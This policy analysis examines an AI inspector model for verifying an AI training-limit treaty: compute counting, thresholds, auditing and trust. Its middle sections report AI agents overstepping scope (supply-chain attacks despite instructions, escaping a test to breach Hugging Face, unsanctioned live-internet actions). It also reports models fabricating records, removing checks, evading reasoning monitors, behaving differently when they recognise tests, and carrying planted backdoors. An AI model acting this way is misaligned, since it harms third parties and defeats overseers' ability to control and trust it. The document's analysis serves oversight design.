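Verification can involve training even if nobody wants a new model. To check that a party trained a model as it claims, Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers repeat parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training. Verifiers pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the declared training from the first, and check whether the result is close to the second. They do this on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the verifier supplies and secures while the inspected party controls what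 leaves the room.

Article VII of the draft lists the "rerunning of declared workloads" among the methods that verifiers may use. But repeating a segment of training optimises a model's parameters, so it meets Article II's definition of a training run, which depends on the process and not its purpose. A lawyer could answer that Article VII specifically permits re-runs and that the specific rule should prevail over the general definition. This argument would probably make re-runs lawful, but it would not settle whether they use up an allowance or need approval from both governments.

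Re-running segments can take a significant amount of compute. Suppose a declared run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP has 1,000 equal segments. Repeating 20 of them takes 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. If the developer falsified a tenth of the segments, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If it falsified only one segment, the chance is 2%, and verifiers who relied on re-runs alone would have to repeat nearly the whole run to be confident of finding it.

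Baker and colleagues discuss one such form of cheating, in which a developer joins records of different training runs and presents them as one. The evidence lies only at the joins, which a random sample will usually miss. Instead of more re-runs, they recommend tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. If those tests work, complete re-runs should rarely be necessary, but researchers have tested such methods only to a limited extent.

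A complete re-run would also leave a near-copy of the finished model on the verifiers' computers. For a declared run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the copy would be a second model just under the main limit. The technical body may already request the final model under Article IV, but it would be new for a rival government to hold a copy. Article XIII bars parties from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, which implies that the technical body, not the other country's verification team, should carry out full re-runs and erase the results.

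Article VII allows the technical body to restrict the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. An inspector that only reads code could run on chips with slow connections, which would make it hard for anyone to retrain it on those chips. But a cluster that repeats large training runs needs fast connections, so it could physically do the work the agreement restricts.

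Baker and colleagues warn that a party could pad its declaration by claiming more runs of the same job than really took place. They propose looking for near-duplicates among the declared jobs and requiring them to be rare. Verification re-runs are duplicates by design, so a party that performed them on its own chips could hide secret training behind them. This is a good reason to keep the re-runs on the trusted cluster and record them separately.

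### Running time

The draft counts the operations that train a model but not those that run it. A thousand chips running an inspector for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^25 uncounted operations, more than twelve times the main training limit. How long an inspector runs can significantly affect what it can do, as it did for Anthropic's auditing agent.

Article XIII partly addresses this. It lets the technical body test models and use the results to revise the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues' commentary gives the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. But the article itself covers only models from "declared training or post-training" within the limits, so it would exclude an old model that nobody has trained since the agreement began, even though that inspector depends most on better prompting and longer running time. The test results can lower the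 ceiling for future training, but they do not limit the use of models that already exist.

Article VII allows the technical body to slow chips down, but the stated purpose is to distinguish running a model from training one. Scher and colleagues deliberately left out limits on running models. They write that such controls would be more invasive, and that in August 2025 existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Automated researchers have since found their own training methods, which weakens that assumption. For an inspector, the gap would be fairly easy to close, because the operators control the room and could agree in advance on how many chips the inspector uses and for how many hours.

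### How the EU counts

No international agreement yet limits training, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training compute to decide which rules apply to a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would impose a ban. The large new inspector, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be below the EU threshold.

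Crossing the EU's line also has milder consequences. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but may still sell it. The EU uses compute as a first filter and capability as a second test, so the developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the same category because of what that model can do.

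Under the Act's preamble, developers should add up the computation from all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A series of small runs would therefore count together. The word "intended" also makes the count depend on purpose, unlike Scher and colleagues' definition. A run repeated to check the original is not intended to improve the model, so on a natural reading it would not add to the model's total, though the drafters were not thinking about treaty verification.

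In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an old model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2 × 10^23 FLOP of further training that the draft treaty forbids would be only 5% of the original compute. The Commission's approach makes sense for deciding which company is responsible for a model, but it would work badly as a treaty limit because the most powerful old models would get the largest allowances for further training.

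None of the Act's exemptions mentions compliance tools, but the Act still might not apply to an inspector. One exemption covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which would not include a model used to judge whether a state has kept its promises. Another covers research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would exempt the inspector's development but not its use. The exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fits better, at least for an inspector that a government runs itself. The duties on general-purpose models also apply mainly to those placed on the EU market, and an inspector confined to a sealed room might never be sold to anyone.

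### Four ways to count an inspector

The simplest rule the parties could add is to count the inspector in full, like any other model. Nobody would then have to judge what a model is for, which matters because a thief or a government could use a good inspector for other work without modifying it. But honest parties would have to inspect with models trained under the limit and by approved methods, while a party that cheated could use larger models and newer methods to hide what it was doing. Counting in full would also leave verifiers short of computation for re-runs if these came out of the same budget as ordinary training.

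Alternatively, the parties could give verification a separate allowance. This suits re-runs, because their size follows from work the parties have already declared. If developers declare 20 runs a year of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each and verifiers repeat 2% of every run, the verifiers need 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, and everyone can check the sum. No similar calculation gives the right allowance for a new inspector, so the parties would have to bargain over it, and governments that wanted a stronger model for other reasons could argue for a larger allowance in the name of better inspection. A separate allowance also would not make the resulting model any less capable.

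Some verifiers might prefer not to count inspection toward the limits, so that they could repeat as much training as they needed and never have to abandon a promising lead because they had reached a limit. This exemption poses little danger for re-runs whose results are erased, since the same model already exists elsewhere. Exempting new models would be reckless. Chips perform the same operations whether the developer calls the product an inspector or a commercial assistant, so every developer would have an incentive to call its model an inspector.

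The last option is to count systems by capability, whatever their purpose. It comes closest to what Scher and colleagues would prefer, and it would cover old models, split training runs and extra running time, all of which their compute limits handle badly. It would also allow a large inspector that reads training code well but can do little else. But the inspector could still be tested only after training. The parties would have to test it with the same tools, chips and hours it will have in use, and retest it whenever any of these change. The best inspector available on signing day might also already be over the threshold.

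On balance, re-runs and inspectors need different rules. Re-runs could have a separate allowance with compulsory erasure, at little risk. The inspector should count toward the limits according to its capability, tested at its permitted running time, and the ordinary compute limit should still apply to any new training. These rules would close most of the gaps in the draft, but the parties would have no right to keep using an inspector that fails the test.

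## What should happen when the inspector reaches a limit?

An inspector that scores just above a capability threshold is nearly the same model as one that scores just below it. But the parties set the threshold because they thought any model above it would be too dangerous for either side to have. Once the inspector crosses it, they have such a model, and it works inside the most sensitive computing sites in both countries.

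A thief who copies the inspector gets a model that nobody may lawfully train. The government whose engineers maintain the inspector could use it for the restricted purpose, for example by having it improve training code instead of checking it. The inspector also reads a rival's code, training logs and perhaps internal messages, so a fault in its behaviour could do far more harm than the same fault in an ordinary model.

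The parties may also learn late that a model has crossed the limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also succeeded in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI announced the results in December. If a treaty had used this test as its threshold, a model on the market would have exceeded it for about three months before anyone reported it.

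The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin, even though the people who made it test such models professionally. If the parties to an agreement wait until a model crosses a limit to decide how to respond, they may have to decide in a hurry, while the model is already working as an inspector.

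### Better analysis finds more violations and more secrets

A more capable inspector learns more from the same records. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, describes this as a trade-off between detection and secrecy. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Routine reports over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is, and an analyst who combined outage data with power use, hiring and satellite images could estimate when the next model was due.

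States have always faced some version of this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of emerging technology and arms control, calls it a feature of any agreement with monitoring provisions. Daley adds that AI makes the problem self-reinforcing. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its data shares less of it. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, so it asks for more access or brings better analysis, which makes the first state more afraid. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

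Daley supports this with the history of nuclear arms control and has no measurements from AI. His example is also milder than a capability limit, since its two states only have to declare large training runs and let others monitor them. But the argument is stronger for an inspector that crosses a threshold. When the parties signed, each decided how much access it could tolerate from the inspector of that time. A stronger inspector can learn more under the same terms, and it can also reread old records. Daley warns that states must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems, which is a good reason to delete inspection records on a fixed schedule and to renegotiate the access terms at every major upgrade.

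Restricting the inspector's output to a verdict without an explanation would weaken the loop, but only until the inspector found a violation. No government is likely to accept an accusation without reasons, and any explanation of why a piece of code breaks the rules reveals something about the code. Daley wants the technical body to specify what each monitoring channel can reveal beyond the compliance claim, test how much leaks when someone asks many questions, and let the inspected party check how others handled its information. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this work does not show that the method would succeed against a hostile state.

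### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

The inspector might also look where it has no permission to. Nobody has tested a treaty inspector for this, but several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents with strong cyber skills and a task to complete.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it in a simulated security test and watched for actions outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated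 targets on the internet. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. One explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid a failure it already knew about, while AISI happened to look for a different one. AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently.

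In July, two OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a cyberattack benchmark with their usual refusals reduced. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts OpenAI's explanation that the models got out of the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they had concluded that it might hold the answers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

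AISI, whose work is closer to an inspector's, also had an incident. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Evidently, an official testing body can lose control of the models it is testing, at least temporarily.

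These agents were given tasks that involved attacking computer systems, mostly with some safeguards off, whereas an inspector would read files and report on them. The 29.2% figure therefore does not measure how often an inspector would misbehave, and a model with no network connection could not repeat the Hugging Face breach. The agents' behavior is more relevant as a sign that an agent may treat a limit on its permissions as one more obstacle to finishing the job. An inspector told to find hidden research could have the same reason to open files that the agreement had placed off limits. The inspected state would consider that espionage, whether or not any person had ordered it. The inspector's auditors would have to work out how to test it for this tendency.

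### The options

Six responses seem possible, and the parties could combine some of them. The table assumes that the United States and China can each veto any change, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. The entries are judgements about incentives, since no parties to an agreement have had to choose among these responses.

| Response | Who gains most | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
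| Freeze the inspector | A party with a secret project, whose methods keep improving | It stays frozen, since neither can upgrade it alone |
| Replace it with narrow inspectors | A party that fears theft or spying more than cheating | They use only the tools both accept, and some work goes unchecked |
| Keep it under stricter security | The state that builds or hosts the secure site | Either can refuse access, and inspection stops |
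| Return to human inspectors | The party with fewer secrets to lose | They settle for fewer visits, or none |
| Raise the limit | Developers already close to it | The old limit stands, and the inspector has to stop work |
| Lower everyone's limit | The party that is behind | A compute cap stays where it is while models under it improve |

Freezing the inspector is cheap and simple, but it works only if the parties do it before the inspector crosses the threshold. It also gives a cheating party years to learn what the inspector misses. The parties could slow the resulting decline in the inspector's effectiveness by updating the list of approved methods and the test questions without retraining the model, though better tools may also raise its tested ability.

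Several narrow inspectors would be less useful to a thief than one general model. One might compare code with the approved methods, another check power records, and a third look for sudden jumps between saved copies of a model. But each could miss a violation spread across all three kinds of evidence, and anything able to combine their findings would start to resemble the general inspector they replaced. Using several inspectors also increases false alarms. If four tools each wrongly flag 5% of compliant work, independently, about 19% of compliant work will get at least one flag.

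A narrow model also might not stay narrow. One way to make such a model is to leave material about the restricted skill out of its training data. AISI tested this filtering in openly available protein models and found it effective and selective, but it might not last if someone trains the model further. A language model that reads code is a very different system, but if it had the same weakness, a thief could train the missing skill back in.

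Stricter security allows the parties to keep the inspector they have, and its burdens are the best documented because AI companies have begun to bear them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face breach. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet, and kept many Astra jobs on hold until engineers had moved them to safer systems. Automated monitors now examine the models' actions and reasoning. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. An inspector running on 200 chips would therefore need about 40 more, a trivial number for a treaty.

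The harder problem is deciding who responds to an alarm. At OpenAI, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. At a jointly run site, either government could use that rule to halt an inspection that was about to find a violation. If both had to agree to stop the inspector, it might continue to misbehave while they argued.

Isolating the inspector from outside networks would remove much of the danger, provided the isolation holds. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that verifiers evaluate evidence on machines with no outside connection, using random samples of records that the inspected party can no longer change. That suits an inspector that only reads. But mistakes in setting up test environments have already let models reach systems they should not have. Anthropic's models,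 for example, entered the systems of three organisations after somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

Using human inspectors would remove the restricted model altogether, but it would give up the speed and secrecy that made an AI inspector attractive. The parties would also have to agree on how many visits to allow, which could be difficult. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments chose their numbers according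 to how much doubt or spying they would accept rather than on seismological grounds. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

Raising the limit would make the inspector legal again, but it would also let every developer build what the parties considered too dangerous a year earlier, which defeats the agreement's purpose. If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, the parties would have to raise the limit every year to keep up with new inspectors, and after four years the permitted level would correspond to 81 times the original compute. The parties could instead raise the limit only for inspectors, but that exemption would need its own safeguards.

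Lowering everyone's limit would leave developers who obey it with less computation to divert and weaker models to help them hide a violation. But a secret project would ignore the lower limit, while a new inspector would have to obey it unless it had an exemption. The parties would also have to decide what to do with existing models above the new limit, some of which anyone can download. Lower limits therefore help most when a treaty's main problem is the growing ability of permitted models, and help little when the inspector has fallen behind the people it is supposed to catch.

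### How companies treated their own thresholds

No treaty has had to make this choice, but AI companies have written capability thresholds for themselves and then reached them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

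On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced that it would release the model soon. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and more defenders would get access later. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards at the Critical level, and the company judged that its safeguards were strong enough, so the plan did not break its own rule.

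In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users, both at the Critical level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and acknowledged that this would hamper some legitimate security research. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. In less than three months, the Critical level had gone from being exceptional for the company's flagship to including a model that costs developers a quarter as much to use.

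In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", among other faults, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI stopped that release because of how the model behaved, whereas reaching the Critical level had only led the company to delay a release and restrict access.

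Anthropic changed its rule for what happens at a limit before it had to apply the rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

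Yet Anthropic slowed down in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first large training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Companies can therefore restrain themselves, but they decide when to start, how long to continue and whether to keep the rule behind the restraint.

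### Would a treaty threshold hold better?

A treaty could remove the most obvious reason for companies to relax their limits. In a July statement, AI company employees argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If a treaty binds the main competitors at once, and each can check on the others, each loses less by stopping. The technical body would also run the tests, so a developer would no longer decide whether its own safeguards were good enough.

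These advantages depend on the parties continuing to want the agreement. Daley points out that a state has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a temporary lead to become permanent. Even willing parties could weaken the threshold without openly abandoning it, by disputing how to run the test or which results count.

Unlike ordinary models, the inspector may also give both governments a reason to loosen the rules, because both rely on it and neither wants to return to more intrusive visits. A veto only prevents one government from loosening them alone. Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties needed to change their agreement small so that it can adapt quickly. Two governments could change it just as quickly to keep an inspector that had become too capable, which would make the treaty's threshold about as firm as a company's.

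The parties could make that harder by agreeing on the consequence before they know which inspector will trigger it. For instance, any inspector that crossed the threshold would immediately come under stricter security, and its permission to operate would expire after 90 days unless both governments publicly renewed it. A warning level somewhat below the threshold would give them time to prepare, which matters given how badly AISI's forecast turned out. A government with something to hide might welcome the expiry, so the treaty would also have to specify how many extra human inspections would automatically replace the lost inspector.

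## Who audits the inspector?

Before two governments let a model read their training code, each will want to know whether it is the model they agreed on, whether its developers built it as they claimed, and whether its judgments are honest and sound. These questions need separate evidence, because confirming that it is the agreed model doesn't rule out a backdoor that one party planted during training, and ruling out a backdoor doesn't show that the model is good at the job.

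### Identity

The parties can identify a file with a cryptographic hash such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single parameter of the model changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Each government can calculate the hash on its own computer when it approves the model, and later compare it with the hash of the copy in the sealed room. They should also hash the model's instructions, its tools and the software that runs it, since better tools alone can make an auditing agent more capable.

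However, a hash covers only files. A doctored server could report the expected hash while running another model, or secretly store what the inspector reads. Baker and colleagues recommend chips that have designs outsiders can examine and secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software. Their list of open research problems includes how to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its design.

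Researchers in nuclear warhead verification face a similar difficulty with radiation detectors. The host fears that a detector will record secrets about the warhead, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. One answer is random selection. Suppose the host supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigged all ten, the inspectors will find out, provided they can recognise tampering. If it rigged only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use that one.

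The same lottery would work for the inspector's servers but not for the model. All copies of the model file are identical, so a trap in one would be in all of them.

### Origin

The parties could train the inspector together to show how it was built. Each side would inspect the code and data beforehand, both would contribute to the random numbers used in training, and they would run the training on a cluster they guard jointly. Either side could later repeat parts of the run and compare the results. This process would be good evidence that the model came from those inputs, but it would not show that the inputs were harmless, and the training data may run to trillions of words, far more than any team could read.

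In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and anyone who used the altered compiler to build a new one from the clean source would still get an altered compiler.

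The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a partial remedy called diverse double-compiling. If you suspect compiler A and have its source code, you first translate that source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting program should behave as A's source code prescribes, although its machine code will look different because T produced it. You then use this new program to translate A's source code again. If A hasn't been tampered with, the output should match it bit for bit, so a mismatch is a sign of tampering. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same trap.

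Nobody has established an equivalent of Wheeler's comparison for trained models. His method works because A's source code fixes exactly what the final output should be, whichever honest compiler starts the process. Training has no such fixed output, because different makes of chip round numbers slightly differently, and over a long run the differences can add up to a different set of parameters. If China repeated an American run on Chinese chips and got a different model, neither side could easily tell tampering from rounding. An exact match on identical chips would be more informative, but the repeat run would also reproduce any trap in the data. Developers also use existing models to write training data and score answers, so a trap could pass from an old model to a new one, much as it passed between Thompson's compilers.

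Joint training is still worth the trouble, because tests alone can miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Their proof doesn't cover language models in general, but an inspector that answers only "compliant" or "not compliant" is close to a classifier. One of their methods tampers only with the random numbers used in training, which is a good reason for both parties to supply them.

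As AI systems build more of the inspector, the parties can learn less about it by reading its code. AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes an extreme case. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese superintelligences propose that the two countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose declared purpose is to help both nations flourish. The two AI systems design the successor and its hardware together, and international monitors watch the United States replace the old model on all its chips. But both designers have goals hidden from people. They build Consensus-1 to carry out a compromise between those goals, and it eventually kills almost everyone.

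A hash would have confirmed that every chip was running Consensus-1. AI 2027 says a jointly designed, treaty-bound AI could work if researchers had first learned to make superintelligent systems follow a specification reliably. In that case, each country's own computers would search for that country's hidden data centres. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence about real models. Still, governments could make the same mistake with much weaker systems if they let the models under inspection write the inspector's code, choose its training data or grade its answers.

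### Planted violations

Auditors can measure how well the inspector judges by planting violations in code and records and counting how many it misses. They know the right answers because they wrote the cases.

Suppose the inspector catches all of 300 planted violations. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of catching all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. After n cases without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to false accusations, which auditors can measure by mixing in compliant work.

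This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the auditors think of 12 ways to cheat and write 25 variants of each, an inspector that can recognize one of these ways will probably catch all 25 of its variants. The effective number of cases would then be closer to 12 than 300, and 12 cases without a miss give a weaker bound of about 22%.

Writing thousands of different test cases would be hard and dangerous. The most realistic example of forbidden research is a forbidden discovery that works, and a collection of 3,000 of those would be worth stealing. The auditors could instead use changes that look like advances but do nothing, although a good inspector might correctly ignore them.

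The auditors should also search for whatever the inspector is worst at, as a cheating government would. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for a model's faults. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. For a treaty inspector, fabricating records would be the most serious fault, because a government could face an accusation based on evidence that didn't exist. Such a search gives no statistical bound, but it comes closer to what a determined cheat would do.

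### When the inspector recognises a test

A perfect score on planted cases is reassuring only if the inspector behaves the same way in real inspections. A model's ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has become one of the main problems in AI testing.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. It used 413 test records and 333 real ones. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit because it asked the models directly. A model at work may not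 check whether it is being tested, or may not change its behavior if it detects a test.

Other evidence suggests that models often do wonder whether they are being tested. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six behaved worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In many runs, the models had misread the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test cases and real ones was only approximate, but the result suggests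 that test scores can be too low as well as too high.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated less when told it was being tested. On a task designed to tempt it, the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

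Anthropic's own figures also show a rise. The company found internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test, and that this influenced a concrete choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Choosing a Chinese model instead would not avoid the problem, since *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

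This weakens the statistical bound. If an inspector catches everything when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence about real inspections. At the recognition rates in the OpenAI study, 300 planted cases would leave between 49 and 129 useful ones. The bound on the miss rate would rise from 1% to between 2.3% and 5.9%, and the auditors would need roughly 700 to 1,840 cases to bring it back to 1%. Even these figures are optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. If it recognised every test, a perfect score on any number of cases would provide no evidence about real inspections.

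An AI inspector that reads files in a sealed room may be less able than a chatbot to recognize a test, because a test can look almost the same as a real inspection. The best place to plant a violation would be in a party's real code, among thousands of ordinary changes. The party would have to cooperate, and it might later pass off a real violation as a test. To prevent this, it could give the technical body a hash of each planted change before the inspection and reveal the change afterward. The planted change would also need matching experiment logs and staff messages, since OpenAI warns that stronger models are better at noticing inconsistencies in artificial data.

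Auditors who have the inspector's parameters could also interfere with its recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour by strengthening or suppressing such signals. The auditors could therefore run the planted cases twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed, and investigate any large difference in the results. A small difference would be weaker evidence, because they might have suppressed the wrong signal.

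### Choosing the auditors

Past practice suggests that each government will want to conduct its own audit of the inspector. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 mechanisms. International bodies had a larger role when one party challenged another's compliance, carrying out 9 of 13 such inspections. The study came out of a short online research project, but the pattern makes sense because a government trusts its own people most, and an outside body is most useful when the parties are already in dispute.

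Each government would probably use its own AI model to help check the inspector's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each misses a fraction p of violations and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss the same violation with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10%, two models with independent errors both miss only 1% of violations. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second model catches fewer than half of the violations the first missed.

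That correlation is realistic for today's strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better answer in 400 pairs where the correct choice was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table applies the paper's measured correlations to two inspectors that each miss 10% of violations.

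| Pair of inspectors | Correlation between errors | Violations both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Frontier model and small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.5, any two | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Two copies of one model | 1 | 10.0% |

The experiment had six frontier models judge answers, which is a different task from inspecting code. All six were American, so the results don't show how independent an American and a Chinese model would be of each other. Using another company's model did not help much, because models from different companies were about as closely correlated as three versions of Google's Gemini, whose average correlation was 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find closer agreement between models from the same developer, but also between more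 accurate models. A different design may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

The small open models were much less accurate than the frontier models, averaging about 66%, but they made different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to the six frontier models, the panel contained about as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, though, against 93.3% for the best panel, which was GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A model far below any capability limit might therefore provide a useful second opinion on the inspector, but it would raise more false alarms, so people would have to check its objections.

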